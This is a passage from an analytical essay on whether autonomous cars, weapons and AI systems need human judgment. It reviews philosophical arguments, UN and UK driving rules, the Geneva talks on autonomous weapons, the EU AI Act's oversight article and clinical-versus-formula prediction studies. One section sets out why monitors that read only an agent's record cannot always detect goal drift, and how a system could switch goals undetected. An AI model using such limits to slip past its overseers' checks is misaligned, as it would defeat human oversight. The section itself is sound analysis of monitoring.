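5. Machines therefore cannot have it, and a person must supply it.

The fact that nobody has built a machine with human judgment is weak evidence that nobody can. In 1905 no device could keep an aeroplane level without a pilot's help, but Lawrence Sperry demonstrated one in 1914. The argument is also somewhat circular, because the evidence that judgment cannot be codified is that machines lack it today, and the
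explanation of why machines must lack it is that it cannot be codified.

Systems that learn pose a more serious problem for Wood and Rebera's argument. Their conclusion depends on an assumption they never state outright, that machines can have only what people can codify. Their own account of opaque systems counts against this assumption. They say such systems develop part of their own programs during training, so nobody may know which parts came from people and which from the data. These systems have abilities that nobody codified, such as recognising faces.

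A defender could say that a trained network is a kind of code, since it is a finite list of numbers. But in that sense "codifiable" means little more than "computable", and people's failure to write judgment down is no evidence that it is uncodifiable, because nobody could have written down the network's numbers by hand either. The argument depends on using "codifiable" in two different senses, so it fails as a proof.

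The remaining claim is about present machines, and people can test it. Wood and Rebera mention the "naked soldier", an enemy who is bathing or enjoying the sun when someone takes aim at him. He is a legitimate target, but many people would hesitate. Wood and Rebera observe that something important can stop a person even when the person was not looking for it. A system trained to find uniforms and rifles may not respond in any similar way. People can find out whether a particular system does by showing it such scenes.

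Their practical advice is also sound without the proof. They treat judgment as a limited resource that tiredness and overload use up. Suppose a commander is coping with a growing attack but expects that one more threat would overwhelm her. She should first seek help from colleagues and from simpler, predictable systems. She should hand a task to an opaque system only if that help is not enough, and then perhaps only the interception of incoming missiles.

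Wood and Rebera imagine a meter that shows a commander's remaining capacity for judgment, from 100 down to 0. They say that if she has delegated anything, she should finish the day close to 0, since otherwise she delegated too soon. This seems too strict, because it leaves her little in reserve for a surprise, and a person whose judgment is nearly gone is badly placed to notice it. Wood and Rebera also concede something in favor of machines, because their advice assumes that an opaque system can sometimes be safer than an exhausted person.

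Wood and Rebera also make an argument that does not depend on codes. They say a machine can take over the functions of a person's role but never the responsibility, which people must then divide among themselves. This would be true even if the machine understood every situation perfectly.

### Probability and expertise

Missy Cummings flew fighters for the US Navy and later advised America's road safety regulator, so her argument comes from machines in use. In an article of 2014, *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, she ranked tasks by the reasoning they need. Some take only skill, like holding an aircraft steady, while others take rules, knowledge or, where uncertainty is greatest, expertise. She thought machines best suited to the skill end and least suited to the expert end. She applied a similar view to driverless cars in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*,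 which appeared in 2023. The argument runs:

1. Driving sometimes requires judgment under uncertainty, which includes acting on imperfect information and knowing whether that information is good enough.
2. People manage this by reasoning from expertise.
3. AI systems instead estimate probabilities from training data, and their estimates become unreliable when the world does not match the data.
4. AI systems therefore lack a kind of judgment that driving needs.

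Her main example is a crash in June 2022, when a robotaxi run by Cruise began a left turn across traffic on a path that would have worked. Halfway through, it predicted that an oncoming Prius was about to turn, and it braked to a stop in the middle of the junction. The Prius, which was going too fast to turn, hit the robotaxi, and people in both cars were injured. In March 2023 another Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected a correct reading from the car's laser sensor. Cummings also cites crash rates, which the cars' later safety records test more directly.

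She still held this view in September 2026. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she says that no car truly drives itself, because remote operators are still "babysitting" all of them. When the power failed in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked the streets while waiting for a response from their operators. She adds that neural networks are unpredictable by design, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. She opposes putting such models in charge of weapons or nuclear reactors.

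Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Language models' answers vary largely because designers have the models pick words partly at random, and designers can turn most of that randomness off. The remaining unpredictability is the kind Cummings described in 2023, when she noted that a car may behave differently on the same road as the angle of the sun changes. The power cut is only partial evidence of what the software could have done alone, because the outcome also depended on how Waymo had divided the work between cars and people. People have lapses too. In a simulator study that Cummings describes, drivers' brain activity fell on average after about 20 minutes, even when they were in charge of the car.

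*Navigating uncertainty* (Cooke, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) most directly challenges her contrast between estimating and judging, though it does not set out to answer her. It argues that human brains and robots handle uncertainty in the same two stages. In the first, inference, the person or robot combines past experience with present evidence to estimate the current situation and the likely results of each possible action. In the second, the person or robot chooses an action by weighing those uncertain results, giving more or less weight to the bad ones. Experiments on human movement fit this description. People combine sight, touch and balance according to how reliable each is, and differ in how much risk they accept.

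One rule for the second stage, among several that Cooke and colleagues list, scores each action by its average cost plus a penalty for how much that cost could vary:

score = E[C] + γ · Var[C]

Here C is the cost, E its average, Var its variance, and γ a number that is larger for a more cautious machine. The machine takes the action with the lowest score. Suppose a car waiting to turn left has two options, with invented costs. Waiting always has a cost of 10. Going has a cost of 0 in 99 cases out of 100 and 500 in the other, so its average cost is 5 and its variance is 2,475. With γ = 0, going scores 5 and waiting scores 10, so the car goes. With γ = 0.01 and the same probabilities, going scores 29.75 and waiting still scores 10, so the car waits.

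Cummings is right that a probability estimate is not a judgment, but a driverless car also uses the estimate to choose what to do. The software's errors in the Cruise crash can be described as a bad inference about the Prius followed by a bad choice about where to stop, and engineers can try to correct both. A human driver who braked in the middle of a junction would have made the same two mistakes, and few would conclude from this that humans lack judgment.

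However, two decision-makers can share a structure and still differ in ability, just as a beginner and a grandmaster both consider moves and compare positions but play at different levels. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks that produce a single set of probabilities tend to be overconfident. They also acknowledge that a model trained in Britain may predict badly in the Netherlands, where people drive on the other side of the road, and that one trained on American streets may struggle with the scooters in Vietnam.

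Engineers can measure how unfamiliar a situation is, for example by training several networks and checking whether they disagree. These methods are meant to give machines what Cummings says they lack, a sense of whether an estimate is good enough to act on. She could fairly reply that the methods have to work in situations nobody anticipated, and that only long experience on the road can show whether they do.

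The second stage also contains a human decision, because no fact about the road determines γ. Cooke and colleagues describe a car so cautious that it skips every exit on the way to the airport, and another that arrives on time but has a couple of collisions. Someone has to choose a balance between these extremes, and at present the designers do.

### What a record cannot reveal

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues mathematically that human judgment is a "structural requirement" of autonomous AI. Its central result concerns monitors, meaning anything that checks whether a system is still pursuing the goal people gave it.

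Suppose that a hospital robot has to take a drug to Mr Jones, and finds him by his bed number. On Monday he is in bed 4. On Tuesday a nurse has moved him and another patient is lying there. The robot cannot see who is in the bed, so apart from the date, which is no help, its log is the same on both days. It received the same order, took the same route and delivered the same drug to bed 4. Li and colleagues use a similar case, in which a software agent must update one service but can reach it only through an alias that might point to another. The proof is short:

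1. The record is the same in both runs.
2. A monitor that reads only the record must therefore give the same verdict on both.
3. The correct verdicts differ, because the robot served its goal on Monday and not on Tuesday.
4. The monitor is therefore wrong about one of them.

Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help. Making the monitor cleverer does not help either, because the proof holds regardless of how the monitor works. An experienced nurse who read only the log would also be wrong on one of the days. Li and colleagues make the same point with a paper's list of references. A made-up reference can look exactly like a real one, so a human or machine reader has to search the literature to tell them apart.

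The monitor needs information from outside the record, which a scanner that reads patients' wristbands would supply. According to Li and colleagues, extra information is enough exactly when any two possible runs that share both the record and that information call for the same verdict. They also say that sensors and automated checks can supply such information once people have validated them. The result does not apply if the record alone determines the verdict, as when a program checks a mathematical proof against fixed rules.

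A second theorem shows that no algorithm can always tell in advance whether a system will keep its goal forever. A system could run another program in the background and switch goals if that program ever finishes. Anyone who could always tell whether such a system would keep its goal could also tell whether any program will ever finish, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that. The theorem concerns an unlimited future and every possible system of this kind. For a fixed period, a checker can simulate the system. People have no advantage here unless they can do what no algorithm can, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that showing this would take a separate argument.

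If nobody can settle everything in advance, checks have to take place along the way, and a formula gives the spacing. Let p be the probability that each step is correct, provided that all the earlier steps were. The probability that L steps in a row are all correct is then at least p^L, because the probabilities multiply. If a designer wants that to be at least some target τ, the longest allowable run between checks is

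L* = floor(ln τ / ln p)

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, ln τ is −0.693 and ln p is −0.0513. Their ratio is 13.5, so L* is 13. After 13 steps the probability of no error is 51%, and after 14 it is 49%. Raising p to 0.99 gives a ratio of 68.97 and an L* of 68. An error rate one fifth as high therefore lets the system go about five times as long between checks.

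A target of 0.5 is an even chance of success, which is too low for a task in which a single error can kill. With p = 0.95 and a target of 0.9, the system needs a check every 2 steps. With p = 0.99 and a target of 0.999, L* is 0 because even a single step is less reliable than the target. More frequent checks cannot fix this, so the steps themselves have to become more reliable.

The checks also have to work. Li and colleagues consider a 100-step task with a check at least every 13 steps, and suppose that each check catches and repairs an existing error 99% of the time. The probability that at least one check leaves an error in place is then at most 3.8%. The formula is the same whether a person or a machine does the checking. It assumes that errors can still be repaired when the check comes, so a check for the wrong drug has to happen before the drug is delivered.

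The human role therefore comes from somewhere else in the paper:

1. The systems in question exist to serve human purposes.
2. Only people, or institutions with the right authority, may set or revise those purposes.
3. Human judgment therefore has a place that machines cannot take over, however much of the work and the checking they do.

This view is reasonable, but it concerns authority, and neither theorem supports it. A scanner can identify the patient in the bed for the robot, but on this view it cannot decide that the ward should start giving the drug to a different group of patients. The human role could also be small, because Li and colleagues allow people to delegate the application of a standard as long as its authority remains traceable to them. A hospital board might therefore approve a goal once and leave everything else to machines for years. Li and colleagues also leave it to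 society to judge whether the board's standard is legitimate.

### Which claims the arguments support

Smith's argument supports the process claim. If engineers built a machine that cared about getting things right, his objection would no longer apply and the machine could work alone. Weizenbaum's position was closer to the human-decider claim, because he thought people should keep certain tasks even if computers became able to do them.

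Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also mostly make the process claim, since they object to how a machine reaches its decision. If machines can never act for reasons, this objection looks in practice like a human-decider claim about killing. It differs because Purves and colleagues allow good enough performance to outweigh it, while the human-decider claim holds however well a machine performs.

Wood and Rebera argue that machines lack a human way of seeing situations, which is a process claim. From this they conclude that people must decide whether and how to deploy them, which is a human-decider claim. The learning objection undermines the process claim. Their point about responsibility supports the human-decider claim even without the process claim, but only in the sense that someone must answer for what the machine does, and a person can do that without approving each of its actions.

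Cummings explains the failures of driverless cars by the way they reason, so her argument has the form of a claim about process, but her evidence is about performance. If the cars built up a long record of good decisions in unfamiliar situations, most of her case would no longer hold, however the software worked. She has not asked for a ban, but in IEEE Spectrum she called for regulators to limit where and how such systems may operate.

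Li and colleagues' argument supports the human-decider claim for decisions about goals, but it does not support the process claim. Under their argument, a driverless car could pass every stopped lorry unaided, provided that people had decided when passing is acceptable.

Liu (2026), in *LERA*, applies the argument for a human decider at the point of action. Liu treats judgment as permission and proposes a gate that keeps a system from acting until it receives a signal that it may. The signal can draw on algorithms and rules as well as human judgment, so the gate guarantees a human decision only if designers add that requirement. The gate also works better for tasks in which the system can wait safely. A weapon does no harm while it waits for permission to fire, but a car halfway through a left turn may not be able to pause safely. Stopping put the Cruise robotaxi in the path of the Prius.

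## What laws and standards mean by human judgment

Regulators and diplomats have worded their standards of human judgment differently, but neither group has asked for a machine that thinks as people do. Road regulators want a driverless car to be as safe as a good human driver, which is the performance claim. Most states in the international talks on autonomous weapons want people to stay in charge of the use of force, which is a form of the human-decider claim.

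### A competent and careful driver

In June 2026 a vehicle standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The rules have two versions because countries approve cars differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that require an authority to approve each type of vehicle and that accept one another's approvals. A matching global technical regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

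UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, while the British government expected early 2027. The later date is more likely for Regulation No. 185, because the treaty behind it gives governments six months to object to a new regulation.

The regulation's general requirement is that an automated car be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". UN News shortened this to "a competent human driver", but the omission of "careful" matters because a skilled driver can still take risks. The clause specifies only a level of safety, so a manufacturer may meet it with software that works nothing like a driver's mind.

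Manufacturers still need to know what counts as a competent and careful driver. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposed an explanation in May (ADS stands for automated driving system). In July, a working group developed it further in an amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under the amendment, manufacturers should explain how they determine what such a driver is and how they apply the idea, allowing for national differences. They may use a reference driver (a mathematical model of a good human driver), a set of behaviours that a good driver would show, or both. The working group did not presume that either approach is better.

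The choice affects what manufacturers test. Suppose a car is passing the stopped lorry when a motorcycle comes round the bend. A manufacturer with a reference driver works out whether the modelled driver could have avoided the motorcycle, and expects the car to do at least as well. A manufacturer with a list of behaviours asks whether the car checked the oncoming lane, left enough room and pulled back in time. The model gives a definite answer, but only for situations that somebody has modelled. The list also covers the decision to pull out, but somebody has to decide how much room is enough.

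The working group also wanted manufacturers to select and interpret data about human drivers carefully. A model built from data on all drivers would include people who were drunk or looking at their phones.

### Why Britain chose behaviours

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered three standards for automated vehicles:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
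- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer, overall, than the average human driver

An example with invented numbers shows how far apart these standards are. Suppose that over a given distance average drivers would have 1,000 injury crashes and competent and careful drivers would have 600. A fleet that has 800 is safer than average drivers but less safe than competent and careful ones. A fleet that has 550, and is at fault in 50 of them, is safer than competent and careful drivers but still fails the middle standard, because that standard's driver is never at fault.

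Everyone who answered the Commissions' consultation wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but otherwise they disagreed. In 2022 the Commissions recommended that the transport minister set the standard. Parliament then set a minimum in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires the minister to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles.

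The government published its draft on June 17, 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that closed in September. It proposed to set the standard at the minimum and no higher. It argued that nobody had defined a higher standard in a way that anyone could measure, and that a stricter British rule would go beyond the international one and delay the safety benefits. Under the ten draft principles, self-driving vehicles should:

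1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly the most vulnerable
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits they were designed for
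10. take account of the territory where they operate

An examiner could watch a vehicle do most of these things. When the department asked people what careful and competent driving is, they mostly described behaviours, such as anticipating hazards, and few mentioned crash rates. Examiners also have experience of assessing behaviour, and Britain's driving test agency has adapted the framework its examiners use for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering something similar, and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

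A few people wanted a numerical target instead, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department decided against this, partly because no self-driving fleet operates at scale in Britain and the department expected trials to produce too little data for statistically significant results. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles without a death suggests how much data a target for deaths would need. The department added that crash rates vary between types of road, some police forces have had trouble recording collisions, and crash figures arrive only after a minister has decided whether to let a vehicle on the road.

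These are good reasons not to make authorisation depend on a numerical standard, but they are weaker as reasons against adopting one later, when a fleet has driven far enough. The minister must already report every year on how the vehicles perform.

The department's approach also depends on the assumption that if each vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do, the fleet will be as safe as those drivers. An examiner can infer a lot from forty minutes with a learner, because a person who looks, steers and brakes well will almost certainly also recognise a bus. This inference is riskier with a machine. The Cruise robotaxi that ran into an articulated bus had misjudged where the bus ended, and might well have driven faultlessly in a test with no articulated buses.

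The principles also still require judgment. Responding to a hazard includes taking "contextually appropriate action", and interacting safely includes being considerate around pedestrians. A car that follows the Highway Code may cross the solid line to pass the stopped lorry "if necessary", so somebody has to decide whether it was necessary. When a manufacturer applies for authorisation, the minister ultimately makes that decision.

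The department does not expect the car to reason as a driver would, and it accepts that automated vehicles may sometimes seem different from human drivers. It left explainability out of the principles because it thought other parts of the rules could address that better. The principle about predictability comes closest to requiring a humanlike machine, but it concerns only what other road users can see and understand.

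### Human judgment over the use of force

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, last reissued on January 25, 2023, requires designers to make it possible for commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Sari (2026), a legal scholar, points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so any assessment it reserves for an operator must be made by a person. Software could therefore never meet this requirement by itself, however good its decisions became.

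The directive allows weapons that choose their own targets and does not require a person to approve each target, although senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before use. In 2018 the United States told other governments that "appropriate" is a flexible word, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon, the kind of fighting and the surroundings. A warship under attack by many missiles at once may have to fire faster than anyone could approve each shot, in which case the captain uses judgment in deciding when to switch the system on.

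### The Geneva text

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that take decisions by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked on elements for a possible agreement. Its draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The purpose was to make sure that people use the weapons lawfully, which includes telling civilians from combatants and avoiding excessive harm to civilians. States were to ensure this by measures such as these:

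- They keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses what the law requires.
- They make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
- They prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
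- They make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself.
- They confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Under this list, no person has to approve a particular target. The draft covered weapons that identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, so people mostly have to exercise judgment earlier, when they decide what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had asked delegates at a consultation whether "context-appropriate" meant that people could sometimes exercise judgment and control indirectly, before the system selects a target.

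The draft therefore contains a limited version of the human-decider claim. It would permit the officer in the earlier example to choose the place and leave the choice of victim to the weapon. The measure on mission parameters also limits how much the weapon may adapt. A human soldier who changed the plan after seeing something unexpected might be showing good judgment, but the drafters did not want a weapon to make such large changes on its own.

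Delegates changed the text repeatedly during 2026. At a January consultation, some regretted the loss of earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. By July the draft contained such wording. In March the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that many delegations thought the new phrase too weak to protect civilians. A commander who thought carefully and acted in good faith, but launched a weapon that nobody could call back, would satisfy a requirement of judgment but not one of control.

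In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) welcomed the July draft's requirement for human judgement and control. But it objected that the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people and no longer limited targets to things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then civilians again. The bus is a lawful target only while it carries soldiers, and a weapon sent to destroy it might arrive too late. A tank doesn't change status in this way, so attacking it takes less judgment.

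More changes came in the last week. The United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the chair telling delegates on September 3 that he had removed a paragraph. Austria noted that the paragraph covered manufacturing, among other things. Some states rejected the word "shall" in it as treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties they already had. The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. By then delegates were speaking of "control and human judgment". In that order, "human" need not describe "control", which may have made the phrase easier for the United States to accept.

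The final report defines a lethal autonomous weapon by what it can do. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the definition, which covers a combination of weapons and technology capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target with loss of life "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A United Nations transcript of September 4 records how the chair meant delegates to read one exception. The exception can apply if the people planning an attack have themselves picked out a particular group of targets, such as one enemy formation. It does not apply if they name only a category, such as tanks, and the system works out which objects to attack.

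States agreed on the wording but not on what it required. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not mean constant direct control. At a later meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form. Austria wanted legal clarity and feared many different national interpretations. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was enough to start negotiations.

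Those negotiations did not get a clear mandate. At the treaty's review conference in November 2026, around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International. Jurist reports that the conference instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to work out an instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether to make it binding.

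### Results on the road and a person in war

Road regulators compare an automated car with a human driver, so a car that is safe enough may drive without one. The Geneva texts set no level of performance at which a weapon could operate without human judgment. One reason for the difference is that a driver who kills someone has nearly always made a mistake, while a soldier may have killed as the commander intended. Fewer mistakes would make a weapon better at its task, but would not settle who should decide to kill a person.

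Both sides in Geneva nevertheless use arguments about performance. Russia maintains that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce harm in war. The ICRC argues in its working paper that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, for example on wounded or surrendering soldiers. This argument would be much weaker if engineers built a weapon that recognised surrender more reliably than soldiers do. The title of the ICRC's December post, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), states the human-decider claim more plainly, and improving the machine would not refute that claim.

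Neither body of rules amounts to the process claim. The UNECE working group calls its competent and careful driver a technology-neutral comparator. In Geneva, the December draft placed legal duties on states and individuals, "not on machines", and according to the ICRC, the July draft included predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Those qualities help people understand and foresee what a weapon will do. A weapon could have all of them and work nothing like a human mind, and they would probably be easiest to achieve in a very simple weapon.

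Road law also involves people, but mainly by making them responsible for the car. In Britain, a regulated company must make sure that an authorised vehicle follows the safety principles, but it does not have to approve each manoeuvre.

### Human oversight in the EU

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act falls between these two approaches. It is about "human oversight" of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that serve as safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity. Once the duties for these systems apply, providers will have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In proportion to the risk, the overseers must be able to:

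- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives a person the power to override the machine, but it does not require a person to make each decision. A control-room operator could let an AI system run a water network for months without stepping in, and the arrangement could still comply. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

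The article depends on overseers doing their job well. An operator who overrides correct outputs makes the network less safe, and one who never overrides anything adds little protection. Experiments are needed to find out whether people override machines wisely, because a legal duty to make overriding possible does not ensure that they will.

Article 14 also covers only some safety-critical machines, because the Act excludes systems exclusively for military use and leaves most requirements for cars to the EU's separate vehicle laws. People who work on weapons are still interested in its approach. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the September talks in Geneva that compared the EU Act with South Korea's AI law to see how states could put "human judgment and control" into practice.

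### Engineering judgment

When safety engineers use the word "judgment", they usually mean their own. Engineering judgment is, roughly, an experienced engineer's reasoned opinion on a point that data and calculation leave open. Under European and American guidance on airliner systems, for instance, designers should assume that any single part can fail, unless any knowledgeable and experienced person would conclude that the failure simply would not happen. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, lists recommended methods for developing software. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended method should record the reasons and agree on them with the assessor.

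The new driving rules will give assessors more of this work. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) records an explanation by Japan's representative in March that the rules rely more on safety cases, manufacturers' safety management and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass marks. An assessor can apply a pass mark by comparing a measurement, such as braking distance, with a number, but has to decide whether the argument in a safety case is convincing and complete.

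The car therefore doesn't have to judge as a person does, but its approval depends on the judgment of human assessors. Switzerland asked whether the draft regulation's requirement on the competence of approval authorities applied to authorities that merely accept a vehicle approved elsewhere. Britain replied that it applied only to those that grant approvals. So a passenger in one country may depend on the judgment of assessors in another.

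Engineering judgment is only as reliable as the experience behind it. Engineers have watched metal brackets crack for well over a century, so an experienced engineer's view that a certain bracket will not break is some evidence that it won't. Nobody has comparable experience of how large neural networks fail, so an assessor's confidence in one may be weak evidence that it is safe. This is a good reason to monitor vehicles in use, as the UN rules require, rather than rely on the assessor's initial opinion.

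### Whether the wording is too vague

Critics have complained that "competent and careful" and "context-appropriate" can mean almost anything. The British government's call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving, and members of the public in its workshops often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. Two manufacturers could build reference drivers, one of which brakes half a second sooner than the other, and each could argue that its own was competent and careful.

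The range of possible readings is much wider for weapons. Asser Institute's *[Op-ed] “AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in Ukraine about two years earlier. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets in an area people had selected. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. Because a person chose the place and time, some governments would count this as human judgment appropriate to a battlefield without civilians, while others would say that nobody judged whether those people should die.

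Sari finds a related problem in the final definition. In a network of sensors, computers and weapons, one part may spot a target, another confirm it and a third attack it, and these roles can change during a battle. The definition doesn't specify in advance which combination counts as the weapon. That makes it harder to say whose judgment the rules require, since a person supervising one part may know little about the others.

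Vague rules can also weaken promises that depend on them. Varella quotes the alleged wording of OpenAI's contract with the US military, under which the company's AI will not independently direct autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no law or policy clearly requires human control, that clause prohibits very little.

There is also a good case for open wording. Judgment is supposed to deal with cases that nobody foresaw, so a complete list of what it requires would defeat the purpose. By Kant's regress, somebody would have to judge how to apply the list anyway. A fixed rule, such as requiring an operator to approve every shot, could leave a ship defenceless against missiles, and it would do little to protect civilians if a tired operator approved everything. A numerical standard for automated driving may not suit every country's traffic,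 and one that is demanding today may be too easy in five years.

Courts have also made open standards work. British criminal law already defines dangerous driving as driving that falls far below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver, and juries apply this without a formula. But juries judge one person's driving on one occasion, after the event. A regulator must apply the phrase beforehand to software that may control thousands of cars, so a mistake about what is competent would be repeated in all of them.

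The British principles and the Geneva measures add detail to an open phrase, which keeps some of its flexibility and gives people something to check. The open wording is a smaller problem for cars than for weapons because of who does the checking. A British minister can compare every manufacturer's vehicles with the same ten principles, monitor them on the road and impose sanctions. Under the Geneva text, each state would largely decide for itself whether its judgment had been appropriate.

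## Experiments comparing human judges with formulas and models

A law that lets a person override a machine improves safety only if the person tends to be right when the two disagree. Psychologists gathered evidence on this decades before modern AI by comparing people's judgments with formulas simple enough to work out by hand. Their experiments bear mainly on the performance claim.

### Clinicians against formulas

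The psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In each, trained people predicted how patients, prisoners or students would turn out, and a statistical formula did the same by combining a few measured facts in a fixed way. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's count of 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one chose them. The formula did about as well as the people or better in all but one. Meehl was cautious about generalising, because nearly all the studies concerned success in training, a return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis.

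One study followed 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk predicted their first grades by entering their school rank and an aptitude score into an equation. Five counsellors predicted the same grades using those two numbers, several more tests, an eight-page form, an interviewer's notes and their own interview with each student. Psychologists usually score such predictions by their correlation with the results, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The clerk's predictions scored 0.45 for one group of students and 0.70 for the other. The counsellors' scored 0.35 and 0.69, so the additional information did not make them more accurate than the equation.

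The sociologist Ernest Burgess used an even cruder method on 1,000 prisoners paroled in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his crime and the length of his sentence, and counted how many were in his favour. Two prison psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time when they predicted success, slightly better than the count's 76%. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30% and 51% of the time, against 69% for the count. The psychiatrists also put an unknown number of men in a "doubtful" category, avoiding some of the harder predictions.

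Grove and colleagues updated the tally in 2000 with a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of 136 comparisons from medicine and psychology. The formula was clearly better in 63, the two were about equal in 65, and the clinicians were clearly better in 8. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. In most of the eight studies where the clinicians did better, they had information the formula lacked.

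Clinicians roughly tied with the formula in almost half the studies, though people often cite this result as an overwhelming win for the formula. When the two tie, the formula is still cheaper because a clerk can apply it for less than a psychiatrist charges, but a tie does not show that replacing the psychiatrist would make anybody safer.

### Judges against copies of themselves

The formulas in these studies had a big advantage because they were usually fitted to records of how earlier cases turned out, which many professionals never see. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, removed this advantage by fitting each formula to one expert's judgments, without using any data on outcomes.

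Meehl had earlier asked 29 clinical psychologists to judge whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the 11 weights, one for each score, that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He then used each set of weights to rate the same patients and compared both sets of ratings with the patients' actual diagnoses.

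The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. The difference was small but consistent, with 25 of the 29 models more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. Even when Goldberg built each model from only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the models were more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

Goldberg's explanation for why the model was more accurate than the psychologist, even though everything in it came from the psychologist, was that people are inconsistent. They get bored, tired or distracted, and so give different answers to the same case at different times. These variations have nothing to do with the patient and can only make the ratings less accurate. The model avoids them by applying the psychologist's usual policy every time.

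### The lens model equation

Goldberg's explanation can be made exact with an equation from the psychology of perception. The psychologist Egon Brunswik had compared judgment to looking at something through a lens. A person can't see the thing to be judged, such as whether a patient will deteriorate overnight, and has to infer it from cues, such as pulse and temperature. Two weighted sums of the cues then describe the situation. One comes as close as possible to what really happens, and the other comes as close as possible to what the judge says. The equation is

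r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

and its terms mean the following:

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes.
- Re is how predictable the world is, the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that fits them best.
- Rs is how predictable the judge is, the correlation between the judge's predictions and the weighted sum that fits those best.
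- G is how well the judge's weights match the world's, the correlation between the two sums.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge picks up something real that the sums miss.

A model of the judge applies the judge's weights with perfect consistency. Its Rs is therefore 1, so the second term of the equation is zero and the model's accuracy is G·Re.

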